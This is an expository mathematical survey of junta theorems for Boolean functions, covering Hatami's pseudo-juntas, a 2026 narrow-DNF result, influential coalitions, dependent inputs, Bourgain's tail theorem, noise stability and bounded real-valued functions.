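Applying the rule can require examining more than $k$ variables. In this example, one has to examine all $n$ to find those that are on. Every variable the rule leaves unread must be off, so its result determines the whole input. At $p=1/n$, *every* Boolean function is therefore a 1-pseudo-junta, even the parity of all $n$ bits. The notion becomes restrictive only when a typical input has many variables on, as with a random graph on $v$ vertices with $p=1/v$, which has about $v/2$ edges.

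Every $k$-pseudo-junta has total influence at most $2k$. If re-drawing $x_j$ changes the output, the rule must read $x_j$ either before or after the change, and summing these probabilities over $j$ gives at most $2k$. Hatami's theorem is an approximate converse. For every $\varepsilon>0$, $f$ is $\varepsilon$-close to a $k$-pseudo-junta with

$$k=\exp\!\big(10^{10}\,\lceil I_p[f]\rceil^2/\varepsilon^2\big).$$

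For independent variables with values in an arbitrary probability space, the exponent is $10^{15}\lceil I\rceil^3/\varepsilon^3$. Neither bound depends on $n$, but both are enormous. For the OR with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem's upper bound on the average number of variables the rule reads is $e^{10^{12}}$, although one is enough.

The proof begins like Friedgut's, by deleting the Fourier terms on large sets. An argument from Bourgain's appendix shows that the remaining terms matter only on inputs where their values are large. When $p$ is small, these are typically the inputs where all of a term's variables are on. The rule reads a set $T$ if the values of the variables in $T$ make it reasonably likely that some term containing $T$ is large. Finally, Hatami averages $f$ over inputs that the rule does not distinguish and rounds the average to 0 or 1.

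For increasing functions and $p\leq\tfrac12$, the theorem improves on Bourgain's. Setting a suitable set of variables to 1, whose size depends only on $\alpha$, $\varepsilon$ and the total influence, raises the probability that $f=1$ to at least $1-\varepsilon$. This can fail if $f$ is not increasing. For example, at $p=1/n$ the parity of all $n$ bits has total influence below 2, but fixing any bounded number of variables still leaves its two values with probabilities of about 57% and 43%.

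Dinur, Filmus and Harsha (2017), in *Low degree almost Boolean functions are sparse juntas*, describe $f$ more explicitly under a stronger assumption, that nearly all of its Fourier weight lies on sets of at most $d$ variables. They show that $f$ is then close to a sum of products of variables, with coefficients from a fixed finite list, in which only a bounded number of products are non-zero on a typical input. Their proof sets most variables to 0 so that the others behave like fair bits, approximates $f$ by an ordinary junta on each of the resulting small cubes, and combines these juntas into one function. This approach avoids hypercontractivity for biased bits.

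### Short reasons for the output 1

Friedgut conjectured that every increasing function of low total influence can be approximated by an OR of ANDs of bounded width. The width of such a formula is the number of variables in its longest AND. The OR of $n$ variables has width 1, and the triangle property has width 3. Hatami's theorem left the conjecture open because the pseudo-junta that approximates an increasing function need not be increasing.

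A preprint from September 2026 proves the conjecture. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation*, show that if $f$ is increasing, $p\leq\tfrac12$ and $I_p[f]\leq K$, then $f$ is $\varepsilon$-close to an OR of ANDs of width at most

$$\exp\!\big(C(K+1)^2/\varepsilon^2\big)$$

for an absolute constant $C$. "DNF", for disjunctive normal form, is the standard name for an OR of ANDs.

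The proof starts from Hatami's pseudo-junta $h$. Each test in $h$ involves at most $d=O((K+1)/\varepsilon)$ variables and is increasing, so switching a variable on never makes an input fail a test it passed before.

The next stage turns $h$ into an increasing function, one variable at a time. For each setting of the other variables, $h$ has a pair of values, one for $x_i=0$ and one for $x_i=1$. Only the pair $(1,0)$ violates monotonicity. With probability $1-p$, Liu and Meng change all such pairs to $(1,1)$, and with probability $p$ they change them all to $(0,0)$. Since $f$ is increasing, its pair can only be $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(1,1)$. The table compares the errors before and after the change.

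| Pair of $f$ | Error of $(1,0)$ | Average error after the change |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | $1-p$ | $1-p$ |
| $(0,1)$ | $1$ | $(1-p)^2+p^2$ |
| $(1,1)$ | $p$ | $p$ |

Treating more variables never increases the average error. Always choosing $(1,1)$ would raise the error from $1-p$ to 1 wherever $f$ has the pair $(0,0)$, and these increases could add up over $n$ variables.

They must also limit the number of variables read. Changing a pair to $(0,0)$ requires extra reading, unlike changing it to $(1,1)$, because the new value at $x_i=0$ depends on the value of $h$ with $x_i$ on, when more tests might pass. The new rule therefore treats $x_i$ as on when it applies the tests. Each variable is treated this way with probability $p$, so it counts as on in the tests with probability $2p-p^2$, less than twice as often as before. This makes a test on $d$ variables at most $2^d$ times as likely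 to pass. Since the error and the amount of reading are both bounded on average, some sequence of choices gives an increasing function $u$ for which both are small enough.

The last stage extracts the ANDs. Take an input with $u=1$ and switch off every variable that the rule does not read. The tests that passed involve only variables that were read, so they still pass, and switching variables off cannot make any other test pass, so $u$ is still 1. Because $u$ is increasing, it equals 1 on every input in which the variables still on are all on, so their AND is a valid reason for the output 1. The rule reads a bounded number of variables on average, so by Markov's inequality few inputs need a reason longer than a suitable cutoff. The approximation is the OR of all reasons up to that length.

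Width limits the length of each reason for the output 1, but not the number of reasons or the total number of variables. The OR of a million variables has width 1, but it consists of a million one-variable ANDs. The output 0 may also have no short reason, because confirming that an OR is 0 requires checking that all its variables are 0. Liu and Meng leave open how many ANDs are necessary and how hard it is to find them. Keller and Lifshitz's theorem bounds the number of ANDs, but only for fair bits and near-minimal total influence. The explicit constants are also far from practical, since for $K=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ the proof allows a width above $e^{10^{13}}$.

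The restriction to $p\leq\tfrac12$ matters. For example, the AND of $n$ variables that are each 1 with probability $1-1/n$ again has total influence close to $2/e$, and it equals 1 with probability about 37%. No formula of bounded width approximates it well, because an AND of a few of these variables is almost always 1, so every such formula is either the constant 0 or almost always 1. Friedgut's conjecture covers all $p$ because it assumes a bound on a different quantity, $p$ times the average number of flips that change the output. In this example that quantity is about $n/e$, which is too large for the conjecture to apply.

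Liu and Meng say they got the idea of choosing randomly between the two changes from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They also used GPT-6 Astra to help write a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

### Inputs between 0 and 1

The OR of rare events also explains a mistake in BKKKL, the 1992 paper in which Bourgain, Kahn, Kalai, Katznelson and Linial extended the KKL theorem to functions of $n$ independent, uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1. They defined the influence of a variable as the probability, over the other variables, that its value can still affect the output. The paper proves a lower bound on the largest influence of the same order as KKL's. It then mistakenly claims that applying this theorem repeatedly gives a coalition of order $n/\log n$ variables that can force either output with high probability, as it does for bits.

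Their own paper contains a counterexample. Let $f$ be 1 if every number is at least $1/n$, and 0 otherwise. Each number falls below $1/n$ with probability $1/n$, so $f$ is 1 with probability about 0.37. Setting any single variable to 0 forces the output to 0, which gives every variable an influence of about 0.37. But a coalition whose share of the variables tends to 0 can barely raise the probability that $f$ is 1, since all the other numbers must still be at least $1/n$.

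Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem*, recalls finding the error as a first-year graduate student, the evening before he was due to present the paper. In 2004 he conjectured that a small coalition can always force at least one of the two outputs.

In the September preprint *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*, Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026) prove this with coalitions of order $n/\sqrt{\log n}$. For an increasing $f$, they set variables to their lowest values one at a time, as long as each step lowers the probability of the output 1 by at least $c\sqrt{\log n}/n$. If that probability falls below $\varepsilon$, these variables force the output 0. If the process stops earlier, the remaining function has total influence towards 0 of at most $c\sqrt{\log n}$. They then encode each variable's value by many bits that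 are rarely 1, so that comparing the value with a threshold becomes an OR of bits. Hatami's theorem yields a coalition of at most $\sqrt n$ variables that forces the output 1.

Friedgut asked GPT-6 Astra whether his own junta theorem could replace Hatami's. The model produced a simpler proof and, after a second suggestion from him, simplified it further and improved the bound to order $n/(\varepsilon\log n)$. This proof sets each variable to an endpoint, 0 or 1, with a small probability $\rho$, and gradually shifts that probability from the endpoint 0 to the endpoint 1. The chance of the output 1 rises by at most 1 in total, and its rate of increase per unit of probability moved is the total influence. The total influence is therefore at most $1/\rho$ at some point, where the junta theorem gives a coalition of size $e^{O(1/(\rho\varepsilon))}$ that forces one of the outputs. To return to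 the uniform distribution, the proof adds up to $2\rho n$ randomly chosen variables to the coalition. With $\rho$ of order $1/(\varepsilon\log n)$, the original coalition has at most $\sqrt n$ members, and the added variables give the stated bound.

Friedgut compares the argument with an observation by Dinur and Safra that every monotone function of bits is close to a junta for some value of $p$, because its measure under $\mu_p$ cannot rise steeply at every $p$. For example, majority on a million voters is far from every small junta at $p=0.5$ but almost constant at $p=0.51$.

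Dinur and Friedgut extended the junta theorem to monotone functions on $[0,1]^n$. *On The Influences of Variables on Boolean Functions in Product Spaces* (2009) records their conjecture that the theorem holds without monotonicity, but a version of the address function is a counterexample. The value of $x_1$ selects one of the other $n-1$ variables, each with equal probability, and the output is 1 if the selected variable is at least $\tfrac12$. The variable $x_1$ has influence at most 1 and each of the others has influence $1/(n-1)$, so the total influence is at most 2. However, any approximation with error $\varepsilon$ must depend on at least a fraction $1-2\varepsilon$ of the other variables.

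### Dependent inputs

All these results assume that the inputs are independent. In the extreme case of dependence, all $n$ bits are copies of a single fair coin. Let $n$ be odd and at least 3. Majority and parity then both return the common value, so they agree on the two inputs that can occur. Flipping one bit of either input never changes majority and always changes parity, so their total flip influences are 0 and $n$. Resampling a bit conditional on the others never changes it, so both functions have resampling influence 0 even though they are balanced. Both are exactly 1-juntas on the inputs that occur, but this cannot be determined from their influences.

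Some results survive when the dependence is weak. Koehler and colleagues prove the KKL theorem and Talagrand's inequality under three conditions:

- changing one variable changes the probability of an input by at most a constant factor;
- each variable interacts directly with a bounded number of others;
- the distribution satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality.

It follows that, for monotone voting rules on two-valued votes, a coalition of order $n/\log n$ voters can again force an outcome.

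Their main example is the Ising model, a model of magnetism in which neighbours on a grid tend to take the same value. The theorem applies if the strength of this tendency, $\beta$, is below a critical value. Above it, most voters lean the same way, and the majority outcome depends on which way. Each voter's influence on the majority is exponentially small in a power of the grid's side length, and a coalition with a vanishing share of the votes has almost no effect on the outcome if it changes them. However, learning how one voter voted shifts the odds of the outcome by a constant amount, and if a large random group all voted for the same candidate, that candidate almost certainly won. Koehler and colleagues emphasise this difference between fixing a variable, which leaves the others alone, and conditioning on it, which changes the distribution of the others.

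In *Discrete Isoperimetric Inequalities via Curvature*, Chen, Chen and Zhang (2026) remove the limit on the number of direct interactions. Let $R_{ij}$ be the largest change that flipping $x_j$ can cause in the distribution of $x_i$ when all the other variables are held fixed. They bound how strongly one flip changes probabilities, and require the matrix $R$ to have bounded column sums and spectral norm at most $1-\delta$, so that the effect of a flip dies out as it spreads. The inequalities of KKL, Talagrand, and Eldan and Gross then hold with constants that do not depend on $n$. In the Ising model, it is enough that each variable's interaction strengths add up to at most $1-\delta$. On a square grid, where each variable has four neighbours, this means $\beta<0.25$, compared with a critical value of about 0.44.

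Parities are no longer orthogonal under such distributions, so both papers replace the Fourier expansion with a process that re-draws one variable at a time, conditional on the others. Re-drawing one variable affects its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on, which makes the process difficult to analyse. Koehler and colleagues bound these interactions directly. Chen and colleagues use a curvature condition, which limits how sensitive the function can become to single flips as the process averages it.

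Neither paper lists a junta theorem among its main results, and a KKL theorem alone does not imply one, as the function $x_0T$ showed. A junta theorem holds for a simple dependent distribution, the uniform distribution on inputs with exactly $k$ of the $n$ bits on. Bouyrie (2017), in *An unified approach to the Junta theorem for discrete and continuous models*, credits it to Wimmer and, independently, Filmus. Flipping one bit would change the number of bits that are on, so influence is defined by swapping the values of two variables. The dependence is very weak. If 500 of 1,000 bits are on, learning that one of them is on lowers the probability that any other given bit is on only from 0.5 to 0.4995.

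## Bourgain's tail theorem of 2002

Friedgut's theorem can fail for a function that is almost a dictator, even when the input bits are fair and independent. The earlier example, again with inputs and outputs of $-1$ and $1$, outputs the parity of a million bits when ten gate bits are all 1, and $x_0$ otherwise. Its total influence is about 978, which is too large for Friedgut's bound to be useful. The version by Eldan and colleagues, which averages $s^q$, has the same problem when there are more parity bits. With a billion instead of a million, the average of $s^{0.6}$ rises from 4.9 to 246.

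The Fourier expansion of this function has two separate parts. Let $g$ be 1 if all ten gate bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$f=(1-g)\,x_0+g\,\chi_P,$$

where $P$ is the set of parity bits. The first part involves 11 variables and has weight $1-2^{-10}$. Every term of the second part contains at least a million variables, and together these terms have weight $2^{-10}$, about 0.1%. Total influence multiplies that 0.1% by a million. The tail above degree 11 is just the 0.1%, no matter how many parity bits there are. Bourgain's theorem of 2002 assumes a bound on the tail instead of on total influence. (It is a different result from his 1999 theorem on biased inputs.)

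### Noise stability

The tail is closely related to how well the output survives random errors. Draw an input $x$ at random, and let $y$ keep each bit of $x$ with probability $\rho=1-\delta$ and re-draw it otherwise. Kindler and Safra (2004), in *Noise-Resistant Boolean-Functions are Juntas*, describe this as an election after which each voter regrets her vote with probability $\delta$ and casts it again at random. The noise stability of $f$ is

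$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho[f]=\mathbb E[f(x)f(y)]=1-2\Pr[f(x)\neq f(y)].$$

For a single bit, $\mathbb E[x_iy_i]=\rho$. The bits are independent, so $\mathbb E[\chi_S(x)\chi_S(y)]=\rho^{|S|}$, while the products for two different sets average to 0. Hence

$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho[f]=\sum_S\rho^{|S|}\hat f(S)^2.$$

When we re-draw 1% of the bits, a dictator's output changes with probability 0.5%, and the output of the function with the rare parity changes with probability 0.55%. Majority on many voters changes with probability 4.5%, and the parity of a million bits changes with probability 50%.

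The formula also bounds the tail. The probability of a change is half the sum of $(1-\rho^{|S|})\hat f(S)^2$ over all sets $S$. For $\delta=1/k$, the factor $1-\rho^{|S|}$ is at least $1-1/e\approx0.63$ on every set of $k$ or more variables, so the weight on these sets is at most 3.2 times the probability of a change. Conversely, for any $\delta$, the probability of a change is at most half the sum of $\delta k$ and the weight on sets of more than $k$ variables.

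### Functions with no tail

Nisan and Szegedy proved in 1994 that a Boolean function of degree $d$ depends on at most $d2^{d-1}$ variables, the bound derived earlier. Any such bound must grow exponentially in $d$. For example, a complete binary decision tree of depth $d$ with a different variable at each internal node can compute a function of degree $d$ that depends on all $2^d-1$ variables.

Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks (2018), in *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables*, removed the factor $d$, proving a bound of $6.614\cdot2^d$. They also constructed functions with $3\cdot2^{d-1}-2$ relevant variables. For $d=3$, their example has 10 variables, and Nisan and Szegedy's bound is 12.

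The proof replaces influence with a quantity that is easier to control when variables are fixed. Let $d$ be the degree of $f$, let $d_i$ be the size of the largest set that contains $i$ and has a non-zero Fourier coefficient, and let $W(f)$ be the sum of $2^{-d_i}$ over the relevant variables. Each relevant variable contributes at least $2^{-d}$, so there are at most $2^dW(f)$ of them. Choose as many disjoint sets of size $d$ with non-zero coefficients as possible. There are at most $d^2$ such sets, so they contain at most $d^3$ variables in total. Every other set of size $d$ with a non-zero coefficient shares a variable with one of them, so fixing these variables lowers the degree of the function. On average, this reduces $W$ by at most $d^3\,2^{-d}$. Repeating the step bounds $W$ by the sum of $j^32^{-j}$ over all $j$, which is 26. For small degrees the simpler bound $W\leq d/2$ is better,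 and combining the two gives $W(f)\leq 6.614$.

Wellens (2019), *A tighter bound on the number of relevant variables in a bounded degree Boolean function*, lowered the constant to 4.416, using the fact that fixing many disjoint full-size sets leaves a function with fewer such sets to fix later. Wellens lowered it again in 2022, to 4.394, according to Valyuzhenich (2026), *An upper bound on the number of relevant variables*. That paper extends the theorem to inputs with $q\geq3$ possible values. For $q=3$, the upper bound is $2.854\cdot3^d$ relevant variables, and decision trees give examples with $(3^d-1)/2$.

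### Nearly all the weight on single variables

The limits for exact degree do not apply once $f$ has a tail, however small. Friedgut, Kalai and Naor (2002) settled the simplest case in *Boolean functions whose Fourier transform is concentrated on the first two levels*. They proved that if $f$ has weight at most $w$ on sets of two or more variables, then it is $O(w)$-close to a constant, a dictator or a negated dictator.

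A short proof starts from the fact that $f^2=1$. Suppose first that $f$ is balanced, and let $\ell=\sum_i\hat f(\{i\})x_i$ be its linear part, so that $\mathbb E[(f-\ell)^2]=w$. Since $\ell^2-1=(\ell-f)(\ell+f)$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that $|\ell^2-1|$ is at most $2\sqrt w$ on average. This is a polynomial of degree 2, and by hypercontractivity the mean square of such a polynomial is at most 81 times the square of its mean absolute value. The mean square of $\ell^2-1$ is therefore at most $324w$. But the cross terms $2\hat f(\{i\})\hat f(\{j\})x_ix_j$ in $\ell^2$ alone contribute

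$$2\Big((1-w)^2-\sum_i\hat f(\{i\})^4\Big).$$

Hence the sum of the fourth powers is at least $1-164w$. The squared coefficients sum to at most 1, so the largest of them is also at least $1-164w$, and $f$ differs from the corresponding dictator or its negation on at most a fraction $82w$ of inputs. If $f$ is not balanced, we apply the argument to $x_0f(x_0x_1,\dots,x_0x_n)$, which turns the constant term into a multiple of $x_0$ and preserves the weight on sets of two or more variables.

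### The theorem

Bourgain's tail theorem covers any degree $k$ and allows a much larger tail. In Kindler and Safra's formulation, for any fixed $\varepsilon,\eta>0$ there is a constant $c>0$ with the following property. If

$$\sum_{|S|>k}\hat f(S)^2\;<\;c\,k^{-1/2-\eta},$$

then $f$ is $\varepsilon$-close to a junta on at most $k\,10^k$ variables.

Bourgain (2002), *On the distribution of the Fourier spectrum of Boolean functions*, originally stated the theorem in terms of the sizes of the Fourier coefficients. For a fixed $\gamma$, if the coefficients smaller than $\gamma4^{-k^2}$ in absolute value have total weight above $\gamma^2$, then the Fourier weight above degree $k$ is at least of order $k^{-1/2-\eta}$ for every $\eta>0$. A function with a smaller tail therefore has all but at most $\gamma^2$ of its weight on at most $16^{k^2}/\gamma^2$ Fourier terms.

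With $s$ gate bits, the tail of the rare-parity function above degree $s+1$ is $2^{-s}$. For large $s$ this is far below $s^{-1/2-\eta}$, so the theorem applies for any number of parity bits. The exponential list is again necessary, because an address function with $k$ address bits has degree $k+1$, and so no tail above that degree, but approximating it requires nearly all of its $2^k$ data bits.

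Computer scientists use the theorem to prove that some problems are hard to solve even approximately. Kindler and Safra describe a 2002 construction by Khot, which verifies that certain Boolean functions have low noise sensitivity. Bourgain's theorem then provides a short list of variables for each function, and the rest of the proof uses these lists.

### Majority and the exponent one half

As the number of voters grows, the vote totals before and after the noise behave like two Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$. These have different signs with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, so the noise stability of majority tends to

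$$\frac2\pi\arcsin\rho=\frac2\pi\Big(\rho+\frac{\rho^3}6+\frac{3\rho^5}{40}+\dots\Big).$$

Comparing this with $\sum_S\rho^{|S|}\hat f(S)^2$ shows that majority has 63.7% of its weight on single variables, 10.6% on sets of three and 4.8% on sets of five. For large $k$ the tail above $k$ is about $0.51/\sqrt k$, which is 5% for $k=100$ and 0.5% for $k=10{,}000$. Since no junta of fixed size approximates majority, a junta theorem that assumed only a tail of at most $0.52/\sqrt k$ would be false.

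Bourgain's condition was stricter than this by a factor that grows slowly with $k$. Kindler, Kirshner and O'Donnell (2018), in *Gaussian noise sensitivity and Fourier tails*, showed that a tail below a small enough constant times $1/\sqrt k$ suffices. Their proof starts with Gaussian inputs. Let $F$ be a balanced function with values $\pm1$ on Gaussian vectors, and let $X$ and $X'$ be independent Gaussian vectors. Then $F(X)\neq F(X')$ with probability $\tfrac12$. We can rotate $X$ into $X'$ in $\ell$ equal steps of angle $\pi/(2\ell)$. If $F(X)\neq F(X')$, the value of $F$ must change in at least one step. The probability of a change is the same for every step, so it is at least $1/(2\ell)$. A half-space through the origin, the Gaussian counterpart of majority, attains this minimum.

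A rotation by a small angle $\theta$ corresponds to re-drawing a fraction $\delta\approx\theta^2/2$ of the bits, so a balanced function changes with probability at least of order $\sqrt\delta$. Kindler and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound of order $1/\sqrt k$ on the tail of a balanced function of Gaussians. They then transfer the bound to Boolean functions with the invariance principle. Under this principle, replacing Gaussian variables with bits has little effect when no single variable has much influence.

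They also simplified Bourgain's own proof. *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (2019) states a version of the theorem with explicit dependence on the error. If the weight on sets of $k$ or more variables is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{C\sqrt k\,(\log k)^{1.5}},$$

then $f$ is $\varepsilon$-close to a junta on at most $(k/\varepsilon)^{Ck}$ variables. A gated majority shows why the allowed tail must shrink with $\varepsilon$. Let $f$ be $x_0$ unless $s$ gate bits are all 1, and the majority of many other bits if they are. For large $k$ its tail is of order $2^{-s}/\sqrt k$, but any junta of fixed size is wrong on about $2^{-s}/2$ of the inputs.

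### How the proof works

Friedgut's proof does not work here because its hypercontractive step bounds the low-degree weight of a variable by a power of its full influence, and large sets contribute to that influence. In the rare-parity function, large sets give every parity bit an influence of 0.001.

Bourgain's proof therefore selects variables by their weight on small sets only. Let $J$ be the set of variables $i$ for which the sets that contain $i$ and have fewer than $k$ members have total weight at least $\kappa$. Summed over all $i$, these weights are at most $k$, so $J$ has at most $k/\kappa$ members. If the small sets not contained in $J$ have total weight $\gamma$, the proof shows that the tail is at least of order $\gamma/\sqrt k$, up to factors that grow more slowly. Hatami (2006) follows the same argument for biased inputs in *A remark on Bourgain's distributional inequality on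 the Fourier spectrum of Boolean functions*.

We group these small sets by their number of members outside $J$, in doubling ranges. Consider the sets with about $m$ members outside $J$, and let $w$ be their total weight. We leave each variable outside $J$ free with probability $1/m$ and set all other variables, including those in $J$, at random. As in the random-restriction proof of KKL, the remaining function $F$ has, on average, weight of order $w$ on single variables.

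Next, re-draw each free variable with probability $\delta$, and let $D$ be the resulting change in $F$. Because $F$ is Boolean, $D$ is 0 or $\pm2$, and so

$$\mathbb E|D|=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E[D^2].$$

The two sides of this equation depend on $\delta$ in different ways. Every variable outside $J$ has little weight on small sets, so no single variable dominates the linear part of $F$. This step uses hypercontractivity for polynomials of degree up to $k$ and requires $\kappa$ to be exponentially small in $k$. The re-drawn variables then carry about a fraction $\delta$ of the linear weight, spread over many small terms. Such a sum typically has size proportional to $\sqrt\delta$, so $\mathbb E|D|$ is at least of order $\sqrt\delta\,w$, up to logarithmic factors.

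The mean square, on the other hand, gets only a contribution proportional to $\delta$ from small sets, plus at most a constant times the tail. Let $A$ be the sum, over the small sets, of their weight times their number of members outside $J$. Then, again up to logarithms,

$$\sqrt\delta\,w\;\leq\;C\Big(\delta\,\frac Am+\text{tail}\Big).$$

When $\delta$ is small enough, the first term on the right is too small, and the tail has to make up the difference.

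How small $\delta$ must be depends on $A$. If $A\geq\gamma\sqrt k$, we choose the range that contributes most to $A$. Since $m$ is at most $k$ and $A/m$ is not much larger than the weight $w$ of this range, $w$ is at least about $\gamma/\sqrt k$. An almost constant $\delta$ then suffices, and the tail is at least about $\gamma/\sqrt k$. If $A<\gamma\sqrt k$, we choose the range with the most weight, which has $w$ close to $\gamma$. Here $\delta$ must be about $1/k$, so $\sqrt\delta\,w$ is again about $\gamma/\sqrt k$.

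A function whose tail is much smaller than $1/\sqrt k$ therefore has little weight on sets not contained in $J$, and the majority rule on $J$ approximates it well. The equation for $D$ requires Boolean values. *On the Fourier tails of bounded functions over the discrete cube* (Dinur, Friedgut and colleagues, 2006) shows that real-valued functions can have much smaller tails without being close to juntas.

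### Very small tails and halfspaces

In Bourgain's theorem, the number of variables in the junta grows as the permitted error shrinks. Kindler and Safra proved that this growth stops once the tail is small enough. For fair bits, their theorem applies if the tail $w$ above level $k$ is less than a constant times $3^{-8k}$. The function is then $O(w)$-close to a junta on at most order $k\,3^{8k}$ variables, a number that does not depend on $w$. The case $k=1$ is the theorem of Friedgut, Kalai and Naor. The condition quickly becomes severe as $k$ grows, and for $k=3$ the tail must already be below a constant times $3.5\times10^{-12}$.

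Kindler and Safra also have a theorem for larger tails, which assumes a tail slightly smaller than $1/k$. For fair bits this assumption is stronger than Bourgain's, but their proof is simpler and also covers biased inputs.

For threshold functions, also called halfspaces, much shorter lists are possible. One of exact degree $k$ depends on at most $2k-1$ variables, as *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* shows, compared with exponentially many for Boolean functions in general. The same paper asked whether Bourgain's theorem improves in the same way. Diakonikolas, Jaiswal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distribution of the Fourier Spectrum of Halfspaces*, proved that it does. Suppose that flipping each bit with a small probability $\delta$ changes the output of a threshold function with probability at most a constant times $\varepsilon^{(2-\delta)/(1-\delta)}\sqrt\delta$.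 Then the function is $\varepsilon$-close to a junta on

$$O\Big(\frac1{\delta^2}\log\frac1\delta\,\log\frac1\varepsilon\Big)$$

variables. In this notation Bourgain's theorem gives $2^{O(1/\delta)}$ times a power of $1/\varepsilon$. With $\delta=\varepsilon=0.01$ and all constants set to 1, the new bound is about 440,000 variables, while the factor $2^{1/\delta}$ alone is $10^{30}$. The price is a stricter noise condition, which involves roughly $\varepsilon^2$ where Bourgain's has $\varepsilon$.

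The proof sorts the variables by the size of their weights, largest first, and looks for the first weight that is at most $\delta$ times the square root of the sum of the squares of itself and all later weights. From that point on, no weight dominates the rest, and the sum of the remaining terms behaves like a Gaussian.

- If this happens at the first variable, the function resembles majority with a possibly shifted cutoff. It is then either almost constant or too sensitive to noise.
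- If it happens only after more variables than the bound allows, the weights fall so fast that the later variables rarely matter.
- Otherwise, Diakonikolas and colleagues fix the variables before that point. If the remaining function is almost constant for most settings, those variables form the junta. If not, too many settings leave a majority-like function, which contradicts the noise condition.

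### Friedgut's condition and Bourgain's

A bound on total influence implies Bourgain's condition for a large enough $k$. The tail above $k$ is at most $I/k$, which falls below $\varepsilon/\sqrt k$ once $k$ exceeds $(I/\varepsilon)^2$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Bourgain's theorem covers every function that Friedgut's covers, but with a list exponential in $(I/\varepsilon)^2$ instead of $I/\varepsilon$. For $I=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exponent is 400 instead of 20.

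The additional functions are those that behave erratically on a small fraction of inputs. If we change the output of a degree-$k$ function on any fraction $\mu$ of inputs, the tail above $k$ rises from 0 to at most $4\mu$, but the total influence can rise by as much as $2\mu n$. The table compares functions of about a million bits.

| Function | Total influence | Weight above degree 100 | Error of the best 100-variable junta |
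|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Address function, 20 address bits | 11 | 0 | almost 50% |
| $x_0$ with the rare parity | 978 | 0.1% | at most 0.05% |
| Majority | 800 | 5% | almost 50% |
| $x_0$ with random errors on 5% of inputs | 95,000 | 19% | about 5% |
| Parity | 1,000,000 | 100% | 50% |

Majority and the rare-parity function have similar total influence, but only the rare-parity function is close to a small junta. Their tails differ by a factor of 50. Majority's Fourier weight on large sets comes from close votes, not from erratic behavior on a small set of inputs. The probability that the margin is below $1/\sqrt k$ of its typical size is itself proportional to $1/\sqrt k$, so majority's tail stays just above the permitted level for every $k$.

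The tail condition is sufficient for closeness to a junta but not necessary. The function $x_0$ with random errors differs from a dictator on at most 5% of inputs, but its tail above degree 100 is almost four times that of majority. With $k=100$, a junta with arbitrary errors is guaranteed to meet Bourgain's condition only if the error rate is well below a tenth of the permitted $\varepsilon$.

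## Real-valued outputs, from 2006 to 2026

Many outputs are not on/off. A probability, a score, or a Boolean function averaged over some of its inputs can take any value in a range. Let $f$ map $\{-1,1\}^n$ to the interval $[-1,1]$. The Fourier expansion works as before, and influence is still the average of $(D_if)^2$, the square of half the change in the output. Closeness now refers to the mean squared difference, so $f$ is $\varepsilon$-close to $g$ if $\mathbb E[(f-g)^2]\leq\varepsilon$. (For two functions with values $\pm1$, this is four times the fraction of inputs on which they differ.)

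### The clipped sum

Friedgut's conclusion is false for bounded real-valued functions. A counterexample comes from the sum $(x_1+\dots+x_n)/\sqrt n$, used earlier to show where his proof needs Boolean values. The sum is unbounded, so we clip it, replacing values above 1 with 1 and values below $-1$ with $-1$. Clipping never increases the difference between two values, so flipping one coordinate still changes the output by at most $2/\sqrt n$. Each influence is therefore at most $1/n$, and the total influence is at most 1.

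For large $n$, the sum behaves like a standard Gaussian, which lies between $-1$ and $1$ with probability about 0.68. The clipped sum has total influence of about 0.68 and variance of about 0.52. Its Fourier coefficient on a single variable is the average of $D_if$, about $0.68/\sqrt n$, so the $n$ single-variable coefficients have total Fourier weight of about 0.47, split equally. A junta that reads half of the variables misses half of this weight, so its mean squared error is at least about 0.23. In the limit of large $n$, a junta of any fixed size does no better than the constant 0.

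A Boolean function can only change by jumping between $-1$ and $1$, whereas a bounded function can spread the same change over many small steps, so that flipping one input changes its value only slightly. Bourgain's tail theorem fails for bounded functions for the same reason. The clipped sum's Fourier weight above degree $k$ falls like $k^{-3/2}$, much faster than the $1/\sqrt k$ of majority.

### The theorem of 2006

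Dinur and colleagues asked how small the tail of a bounded function must be to guarantee that the function is close to a junta. Their first example is a smoothed majority. Its value $f(x)$ is the average majority outcome when each bit of $x$ is kept with probability $\tfrac12$ and re-drawn otherwise. This is an average of values $\pm1$, so it lies between $-1$ and $1$. Smoothing multiplies the Fourier coefficient on a set $S$ by $2^{-|S|}$ and its weight by $4^{-|S|}$. The weight on single variables falls only from 0.637 to 0.159, but the weight above degree 10 is less than one part in four million. All variables count equally, as in the clipped sum, so no small junta is close.

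An exponentially small tail is therefore not enough. The theorem of Dinur and colleagues requires a still smaller one. For some constant $C$ and every $k\geq2$, if a function with values in $[-1,1]$ satisfies

$$\sum_{|S|>k}\hat f(S)^2\;\leq\;\exp\!\big(-C\,k^2\log k/\varepsilon\big),$$

then it is $\varepsilon$-close to a junta on at most $2^{Ck}/\varepsilon^2$ variables.

The proof drops the terms of degree above $k$ from the Fourier expansion of $f$, leaving a polynomial $g$, and keeps the variables with noticeable influence on $g$. Suppose that the other variables still account for a sizeable part of $g$. The contributions of many weak variables sometimes add up, so $|g|$ exceeds 2 on a small but not negligible fraction of inputs. Since $|f|\leq1$, the two functions differ by at least 1 there. But the mean square of $f-g$ equals the Fourier weight of $f$ above degree $k$, which the theorem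 assumes is too small for this.

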